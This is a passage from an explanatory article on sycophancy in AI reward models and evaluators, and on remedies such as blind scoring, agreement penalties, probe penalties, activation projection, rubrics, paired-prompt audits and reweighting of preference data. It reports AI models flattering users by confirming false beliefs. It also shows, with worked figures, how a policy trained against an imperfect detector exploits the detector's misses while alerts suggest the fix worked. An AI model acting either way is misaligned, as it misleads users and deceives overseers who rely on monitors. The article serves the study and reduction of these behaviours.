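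More than a quarter of the false effects therefore survived in the main tests, perhaps because models from different companies share some of their faults. The threshold for a false effect was also low, since a rate of 53% on the food task counted, although a conventional test with 100 pairs of days would have required 59%. Waiting for a future model protects only the labels. An analyst who already has the sales figures could still have chosen the dates after looking at them.

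Registering a whole set of analyses is less rigid than registering one. In Gao and Xiao's system, one agent lists the reasonable choices for a study and another discards the invalid ones before anyone has computed an estimate. Further agents then run every remaining combination and check the work. On ten published papers, this took hours and cost tens of dollars per paper. For two of them, the published result was not significant in any valid analysis. The system runs every valid combination instead of selecting a preferred one, but it relies heavily on the agent that decides which choices are valid.

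### If the reviewer is agreeable too

The reviewers discussed so far had no stake in the answer. An agreeable reviewer can create a slant even when the analysts have none. Suppose half of all sound analyses of the campaign find a lift and half don't. A reviewer who knows what the company hopes for approves 90% of the analyses that find a lift and 60% of those that don't. Then 60% of the approved reports find a lift, and all the approved reports are certified as using good methods. If agents learn from the top-rated reports, as they did in the stock-trading study, later analyses will copy the slant.

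The m-value depends on a reviewer to decide which analyses belong in the pool, so it has the same fault. In the earlier example, 20 of 1,000 analyses showed a lift of at least 2.5%, which gave an m-value of 0.04. If the reviewer passes those 20 but rejects half of the other 980 for being too cautious, the pool shrinks to 510 and the m-value rises to about 0.08, which makes the report look ordinary even though the analyst has changed nothing.

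Selective replay depends less on a reviewer's opinion of quality. If an agreeable reviewer helps the agent choose its analysis, the researcher can include the reviewer in every replay, and any favouritism that varies with the results will show up in the two rates. But a model still has to judge whether each replay chose the same analysis as the original. If that model is biased toward protecting the finding, it can report false matches on unfavourable subsamples. In the sales example, raising the match rate on those subsamples from 10% to 30% would cancel the correction and leave the p-value at 0.03.

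With a registered plan, the main risk is that a reviewer will accept unjustified exceptions to it. An agreeable reviewer may accept that the analyst had to drop three bad days because of a website fault, without asking whether three good days had the same fault. Comparing the plan with the code that ran is mostly mechanical, and would show the three missing days regardless of the result anyone wanted. Deciding whether to excuse them takes judgement, so it should be done by someone who doesn't know which way dropping them moves the result.

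## Ways to build an evaluator that keeps agreement apart from quality

A reviewer who doesn't know which result the company hopes for can't favour it. Developers can apply the same principle to any evaluator by hiding the user's view from it. They can also score tone separately from accuracy, subtract a penalty for agreement, edit the reward model's internals, rewrite the rubric or change the training data. Each method has a drawback, usually because what users say can bias the evaluator but also includes information it needs.

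### Hiding the user's view

In blind scoring, another model rewrites the user's message to remove the user's opinion before the evaluator receives it. For example, "I'm sure the campaign worked, can you confirm it?" becomes "Did the campaign raise sales?" The evaluator then compares each report on the campaign with the data, and can't reward agreement with a belief it wasn't shown. The rewriting model also has to edit the reports, since an opening such as "You were right about the campaign" reveals the belief. Nobody has to decide whether the belief is true, so blind scoring costs little to run on millions of conversations.

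The evidence for rewriting the user's message is indirect, because it comes from a study of models' replies rather than evaluators' scores. The UK government's AI Security Institute found that sycophancy in replies varies with the type of input, its perspective (such as first or third person) and how certain the user claims to be, all of which rewriting can change.

A milder rewrite attributes the belief to someone else, as in "A colleague thinks the campaign worked". This probably removes only part of the bias, since in tests by Atwell and colleagues, most of GPT-4o mini's shift remained when a third party held the opinion.

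The rewrite also has to remove cues about how the user will react to disagreement. Across the 14 assistants that Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested without a user profile, inappropriate agreement averaged 34.2% when the user seemed closed to disagreement and 14.0% when the user seemed open to it. A rewrite that deletes the user's belief but keeps "I don't want to hear otherwise" could leave much of the pressure to agree.

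Blind scoring fails when the evaluator needs the user's view to judge the answer. If the analyst asks, "I think a 95% interval means that 95% of shops saw a lift, is that right?", removing the belief would also remove the question. If someone mentions in passing that they plan to double their medication, the response needs to address the plan, but an evaluator that never saw the plan would score a response that ignores it just as highly. The evaluator also needs to see the user's preferences. It can't reward a response for including the bar charts that the analyst asked for if the rewrite has deleted the request.

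A developer could delete beliefs and keep facts, preferences and plans, but people mix them. For example, an analyst might write "Sales obviously rose, because the northern shops ran out of stock", which contains a belief and some evidence for it. Keeping the sentence reveals the belief to the evaluator, but deleting it removes the evidence too. A practical compromise is to keep only "the northern shops ran out of stock", although the evaluator may still guess what the analyst thinks.

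Even if the evaluator can't see the analyst's message, the model writing the sales reports can, and it may use a flattering method in all sixteen drafts. In that case the evaluator won't reward the slant, but it will have no unslanted draft to pick.

### Scoring correctness and manner separately

A developer who wants warm responses can ask one judge whether a response is correct and another whether it is considerate. How the developer combines the two scores matters a great deal. In this invented example, correctness is scored as before, and warmth is worth 2 points.

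| Report | Correctness | Manner | Simple sum | Manner counts only if correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm, confirms the belief | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Curt, confirms the belief | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Warm, cautious | 2.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Curt, cautious | 2.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The warm, cautious report scores highest under both rules. But if the policy hasn't produced one, the warm report that misleads the analyst scores higher under the simple sum than the curt one that doesn't. The rule in the last column gives no points for manner to any report that scores below 1.5 for correctness, so warmth can't make up for a wrong verdict. This precaution seems worthwhile because Ibrahim and colleagues found that training models to be warm made them less accurate, which suggests that drafts that are both warm and accurate may be scarce at first.

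The scores for agreement and quality also need separate prompts, because a judge that marks both at once may give a pleasant report a higher mark for correctness. A developer can reduce this risk further by having another model list the report's claims in plain language and showing the correctness judge only that list. This takes at least three model calls instead of one, and the list may omit a caveat that changes the meaning.

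Some misleading responses pass both checks. A report might open with "Great news!", describe the 1.2% lift and put the interval in a footnote. Every claim is true and the tone is friendly, yet most readers would conclude that the campaign worked. One remedy is to ask a judge what probability of success the report conveys, as Botas and colleagues did with models' responses, and compare that with the probability the data support.

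ChatGPT's settings already separate manner from content to some extent. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe a menu in which users choose a base style and tone and adjust warmth and emoji use. The menu doesn't guarantee the same verdict at every setting, so a developer would have to check by asking the same factual questions at each one.

When people read the evaluator's output directly, as authors do with an AI reviewer, the developer can have one model score the work before a second model writes the comments. The second model can use whatever tone the author prefers, but it can't change the score.

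### Subtracting a penalty for agreeing with a false belief

If a reward model pays a bonus for agreement, a developer can subtract it again. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* derives the smallest penalty that stops training from making agreement with false beliefs more common. The corrected score of a response y is

corrected(y) = r(y) - λ × A(y) × F

where r(y) is the original score, A(y) is 1 if the response agrees with the user and 0 if it doesn't, and F is 1 if the user's belief is false and 0 otherwise. The smallest sufficient penalty is

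λ = max(0, (1/β) × ln(m1/m0))

As before, β is the optimisation strength, m1 is the average of e^(βr) over the base policy's agreeing responses, and m0 is the average over its correcting responses.

Suppose every confirming report scores 0.5 higher than every correcting one, and β is 2. Then m1/m0 is e^(2 × 0.5), its logarithm is 1, and dividing by β gives a penalty of 0.5. In this simple case the penalty equals the gap in scores, whatever the value of β. A policy that confirmed the false belief 40% of the time before training would do so 64% of the time after ordinary training, but still 40% of the time after training with the penalty.

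The penalty produces the policy closest in KL divergence to the result of ordinary training, among all policies that agree no more often than the base policy. It reduces the reward for every agreeing response by the same amount, so the rankings among agreeing responses and among the others stay the same, and the policy can still learn to write more clearly.

The 40% is also the main drawback, because the penalty keeps training from making the policy worse but doesn't make it better. Improving the policy requires a larger penalty. With λ at 1.0, correcting reports would score 0.5 higher than confirming ones, and the policy would confirm the belief about 20% of the time.

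When scores vary within each group, the right penalty depends on how hard the developer optimises. The evaluator in the earlier example gives every correction a 1, the most persuasive 5% of confirming drafts a 4 and the other confirming drafts a 0. It needs no penalty when β is 0.5, but a penalty of about 1.5 when β is 2. That penalty controls only how often the policy agrees. It keeps confirming reports at 40% of the total, but the persuasive kind still grows from 5% of confirming reports to more than 99%.

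Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt takes a lot of computation, so the paper also proposes a single penalty that keeps average agreement from rising. The average can hide increases on some prompts. In the earlier example where the gap favoured agreement on only 35% of prompts, average agreement fell without any penalty. The single penalty would therefore be zero, even though agreement rose on those prompts.

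### Detecting agreement and false beliefs

The penalty requires a detector for A, such as an LLM judge, a small trained classifier or a probe that reads a model's internal activity. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* warns that agreement is often implicit or expressed through selective framing, and that a policy trained against an imperfect detector may exploit its errors.

To see how serious this can be, suppose the detector flags 80% of confirming reports, misses the 20% that only imply success, and never flags a correcting report. The gap and the penalty are both 0.5.

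| Optimisation strength β | Agreement with a perfect detector | Agreement with the imperfect detector |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40% | 47% |
| 10 | 40% | 95% |

Reports that the detector misses keep their full bonus, so strong optimisation fills the output with them. The detector would then flag very few reports, and a developer who monitored only its alerts would think the penalty had worked.

The penalty also requires someone to know that the belief is false. That need not be the evaluator, which could simply score accuracy if it could recognise false beliefs. Developers often have reference answers for their training questions that the reward model never sees, and can use them to set F. They then have to hope that what the policy learns on those questions carries over to questions without known answers. If a reference answer is wrong, the penalty applies to deserved agreement. When the data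 show a clear lift, a mistaken penalty of 0.5 still leaves the correct, confirming report ahead, but reduces its predicted win rate from 73% to 62%.

The paper doesn't test its penalty, but Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, had already tested a similar one. They trained a probe on a reward model's internal activity to distinguish sycophantic answers from others. They then scaled the probe's output so that it typically varied three quarters as much as the reward, and subtracted it from the reward.

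The test used 300 poems. A chatbot gave feedback on each poem three times, once when the user expressed no opinion, once when the user claimed to like the poem, and once when the user claimed to dislike it. GPT-4 judged whether the feedback was more positive with each stated opinion than without one. Sycophancy is the difference between how often this happened when the user claimed to like the poem and when the user claimed to dislike it, because a critic who ignores the user's opinion should have similar rates for both.

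Papadatos and Freedman used best-of-N sampling with up to 32 responses. As N grew, the original reward selected increasingly sycophantic feedback, while the corrected reward selected less sycophantic feedback. This is reasonable evidence that a penalty can change which response a user sees, but it is less informative about training. The main experiment didn't update the chatbot, and a chatbot trained against a probe has more chance to exploit it. The researchers acknowledge that probes can be brittle, and they left the trade-off with performance to later work, so the feedback may have become less sycophantic without becoming more accurate.

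### Removing the agreement direction

Instead of subtracting a penalty from the score, a developer can try to delete the information about agreement before the reward model computes the score. Fein and colleagues did this with null-space projection, which works as follows:

1. Give the reward model many questions with an answer suggested by the user, each followed once by a response that agrees and once by one that disagrees.
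2. Record the activations for each response, meaning the long list of numbers from which the reward model calculates its score.
3. Subtract the average activations for disagreement from the average for agreement, and scale the result to length 1. This is the agreement direction, p.
4. For every new response with activations h, remove the part that lies along p:

h_new = h - (p·h)p

In two dimensions, if p is (1, 0) and h is (3, 4), then p·h is 3 and the new activations are (0, 4). The reward model scores the new activations. Two responses whose activations differ only along p now get the same score, and nobody has to measure the bonus or detect agreement in new text.

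Projection worked well on the bias against hedging, but not on sycophancy. In the earlier results, agreement with wrong suggestions usually fell. The next table adds agreement with correct suggestions on questions the reward model had answered wrongly by itself, where agreeing with the user helps. Each figure is a simple average over four sets of questions.

| Reward model | Followed a wrong suggestion, before and after | Followed a right suggestion, before and after |
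|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 67%, 64% | 44%, 29% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 46%, 35% | 47%, 26% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 26%, 18% | 44%, 26% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 52%, 50% | 82%, 28% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 29%, 24% | 39%, 27% |

Every model lost more helpful than harmful agreement. The difference was most striking in the AllenAI model, which still followed wrong suggestions about half the time but lost most of its ability to learn from right ones. After the projection, all five models chose the right answer on these questions 26% to 29% of the time, little better than guessing among four options.

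The method fails because p represents agreement of any kind, so deleting it affects responses that agree with a correct analyst as well as those that agree with a mistaken one. Fein and colleagues tested whether a simple classifier could use the activations to tell these two kinds of agreement apart. It scored between 0.49 and 0.77, depending on the reward model, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Scores for distinguishing long responses from short ones were 0.84 to 1.00. The reward models seem to have no single direction for unwarranted agreement that a developer could delete.

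Removing only part of p might do less harm, but would probably weaken both kinds of agreement. A developer could also apply the projection only when the user's belief is false, but would again need to know which beliefs are false.

### Rubrics that reward warranted agreement

An LLM judge follows written criteria, so its developer can specify when agreement deserves credit. The grader that Bhattacharjee and colleagues built is a useful template because it labels the user's claim before judging the response and counts a strong challenge to a valid claim as a separate fault. On 99 examples held out from its instructions, the grader matched experts' yes-or-no judgements 92.9% of the time.

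A rubric can reward sycophancy without using the word "agree". Of the 50 values that the same researchers found most likely to make a judge favour sycophantic responses, 86% involved emotional validation, 76% excessive confidence, and 52% matching the user's opinion. A criterion such as "makes the user feel understood" can therefore favour sycophantic responses. A safer one is "acknowledges the user's hopes and states what the data support", which rewards warmth without rewarding the wrong verdict.

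It is uncertain how much a better rubric would improve a trained policy. In the training experiment, rubrics that rewarded the opposite of values such as supportiveness reduced inappropriate agreement by only about one percentage point compared with a neutral judge. But those rubrics penalised prosocial values, and a rubric that rewarded warranted agreement instead might do better. Using such a rubric would require labelling claims during training, whereas the researchers' evaluation used labels prepared in advance.

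### Auditing with paired prompts

Whatever method a developer chooses, paired prompts can show whether the evaluator still rewards agreement. The developer writes two versions of a message that differ only in the user's stated view and has the evaluator score the same responses under each.

Suppose one report says that the campaign worked and another says that it failed, and the data support neither. An evaluator with a bonus of 1.5 that also likes good news, by 0.4, scores the optimistic report 1.9 higher when the analyst hopes for success and 1.1 lower when the analyst hopes for failure. The two biases can be separated as follows:

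agreement bonus = (1.9 - (-1.1)) / 2 = 1.5

preference for good news = (1.9 + (-1.1)) / 2 = 0.4

An audit that tested only hopeful analysts would have combined them into a single bias of 1.9. The poem test guards against a similar mistake by including both like and dislike versions. If the researchers had tested only the like version, a chatbot that became more positive whenever a user mentioned any opinion would have looked sycophantic.

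The number of pairs needed depends on how much the bonus varies between prompts. If its standard deviation is 2, an audit needs about 125 prompts for an 80% chance of detecting an average bonus of 0.5. That is few enough to repeat the audit for each subject, which matters because a reward model can score agreement higher on some questions and correction higher on others.

An evaluator that ignored users completely would pass this audit, so the developer also needs pairs in which one version contains real evidence, such as the analyst pointing out that the data omit a region. The two versions in each of these pairs should get different scores. Versions that add credentials belong in this group, because "I'm a statistician" is some evidence about who is right.

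Averaging each response's scores over the two opposing views in a pair only halves the bonus for reports that take a side. With a bonus of 1.5, the reports claiming success and failure each rise from 1.0 to 1.75, while the cautious report stays at 2.0 because it agrees with neither analyst. Its lead shrinks from 1.0 to 0.25, and a bonus above 2 would reverse the ranking.

### Changing the preference data or the people who label it

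A reward model learns to favor agreement because people's choices favor it, so the most direct remedy is to change the data. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend checking datasets by the validity of the user's claim, the subject and the user's openness to disagreement, then reweighting the parts where people preferred agreement but the user needed correction.

Suppose raters compare 100 pairs of responses, each with one response that confirms a false belief and one that corrects it, and they choose the confirming response in 62. Weighting each of the other 38 choices by 62/38, or about 1.6, gives the two sides equal total weight, so the reward model no longer learns an average preference for agreement from these comparisons. But some of the 62 confirming responses may have won because they were clearer, and reweighting then teaches the reward model to value clarity less. Collecting new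 pairs in which the responses differ only in whether they agree avoids this problem but costs more.

Weights that suit one dataset may not suit another. In Chatbot Arena, the preference for the more agreeable response grew from 7.8 points on low-stakes claims to 16.3 on high-stakes ones, but in HH-RLHF it shrank from 12.5 to 2.9. The researchers audited these datasets but didn't train a model on reweighted versions, so any benefit from reweighting remains untested.

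A developer can also have someone other than the user choose between the responses. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* suggests that this would weaken the bias that arises when raters share the user's false belief. For example, suppose 30% of people hold a misconception and choose the response that confirms it 80% of the time, while everyone else chooses that response 35% of the time. If only people with the misconception ask the question, and they rate the responses themselves, the confirming response wins 80% of comparisons. If independent raters drawn from the whole population choose instead, it wins about 49%. In the Bradley-Terry model, the learned reward gap falls from 1.39 in favour of the confirming response to almost zero.

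However, independent raters know less about what the user needs. They can judge whether the sales data support the claim, but not whether the report answers the question the analyst had in mind. A sensible division is to have users rate style and usefulness while independent raters judge accuracy, which provides the data for separate correctness and manner scores.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic say they aim for

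Both companies state publicly that their models should not be sycophantic. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) publicly describes how the company's models should behave. The February 2025 version, quoted in *Enterprise Sycophancy* (2026), says that the assistant shouldn't agree to everything and "may politely push back" when a request runs against the user's best interests. The October 2025 version lists expressing uncertainty as one way to limit harm from a model's mistakes. Training a policy with a reward model that penalises hedging would work against this aim.

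OpenAI has since made the document more specific about agreement. According to OpenAI, the October 2025 revision added examples in which the assistant responds to delusions or mania by acknowledging people's feelings without reinforcing inaccurate ideas, an approach similar to scoring manner and correctness separately. The August 18, 2026 revision clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises. An evaluator needs to distinguish the two because a false premise needs a correction, while an unsupported one needs a caveat.

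A written aim doesn't ensure that training follows it. *SpecEval* (2025), which examines how well models follow their developers' published rules, cites the sycophantic GPT-4o update as an example, since OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy at the time. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents OpenAI's tests of how well its models follow the Model Spec.

Anthropic uses its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, as a standard for an evaluator. The constitution mostly explains why Claude should behave in certain ways, with firm rules for some high-stakes cases. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how the company wrote artificial conversations about relationships in which the user pushes back or gives a lot of one-sided detail. Claude produced two responses to each, and a separate copy of Claude graded how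 well they followed the constitution. This kind of evaluator doesn't depend on users' approval, but it may miss the same problems as the model it grades.

### What the companies measure

The same study examined about 38,000 conversations from March and April 2026 in which people asked for personal guidance. An automated grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, checked whether Claude pushed back when appropriate, held its position when challenged, praised ideas in proportion to their merit and spoke frankly. It found sycophancy in 9% of the conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Conversations about relationships made up 12% of the total, so they accounted for about a third of the sycophantic ones.

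The figure for spirituality is hard to interpret. Evidence can't settle many claims about faith, so a grader that checks for pushback may label an assistant sycophantic for respecting a user's belief. Rewarding a model for holding its position carries a similar risk, because the user may have given a good reason to change it. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations in which people pushed back and 9% of the others, but some of the people who pushed back were presumably right.

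Anthropic tested newer models by having them continue real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic, as if the new model had written the earlier replies. This is a hard test because models tend to stay consistent with what they have already written. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 in conversations about relationships, and it also improved on other subjects. The company says it can't attribute the improvement to the new training data, since much else changed between the models.

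Sycophancy rates from different companies aren't comparable, because each company chooses its own conversations and grader. On a shared set of messages that Bhattacharjee and colleagues designed to invite agreement, 14 models without a user profile agreed inappropriately at rates from 0.18% to 47.88%, with some Claude models near the low end. Such a wide range suggests that developers can greatly reduce sycophancy, but these figures measure assistants, not how much the private evaluators used in training reward agreement. A company could measure that by running paired prompts on its own reward models and judges.
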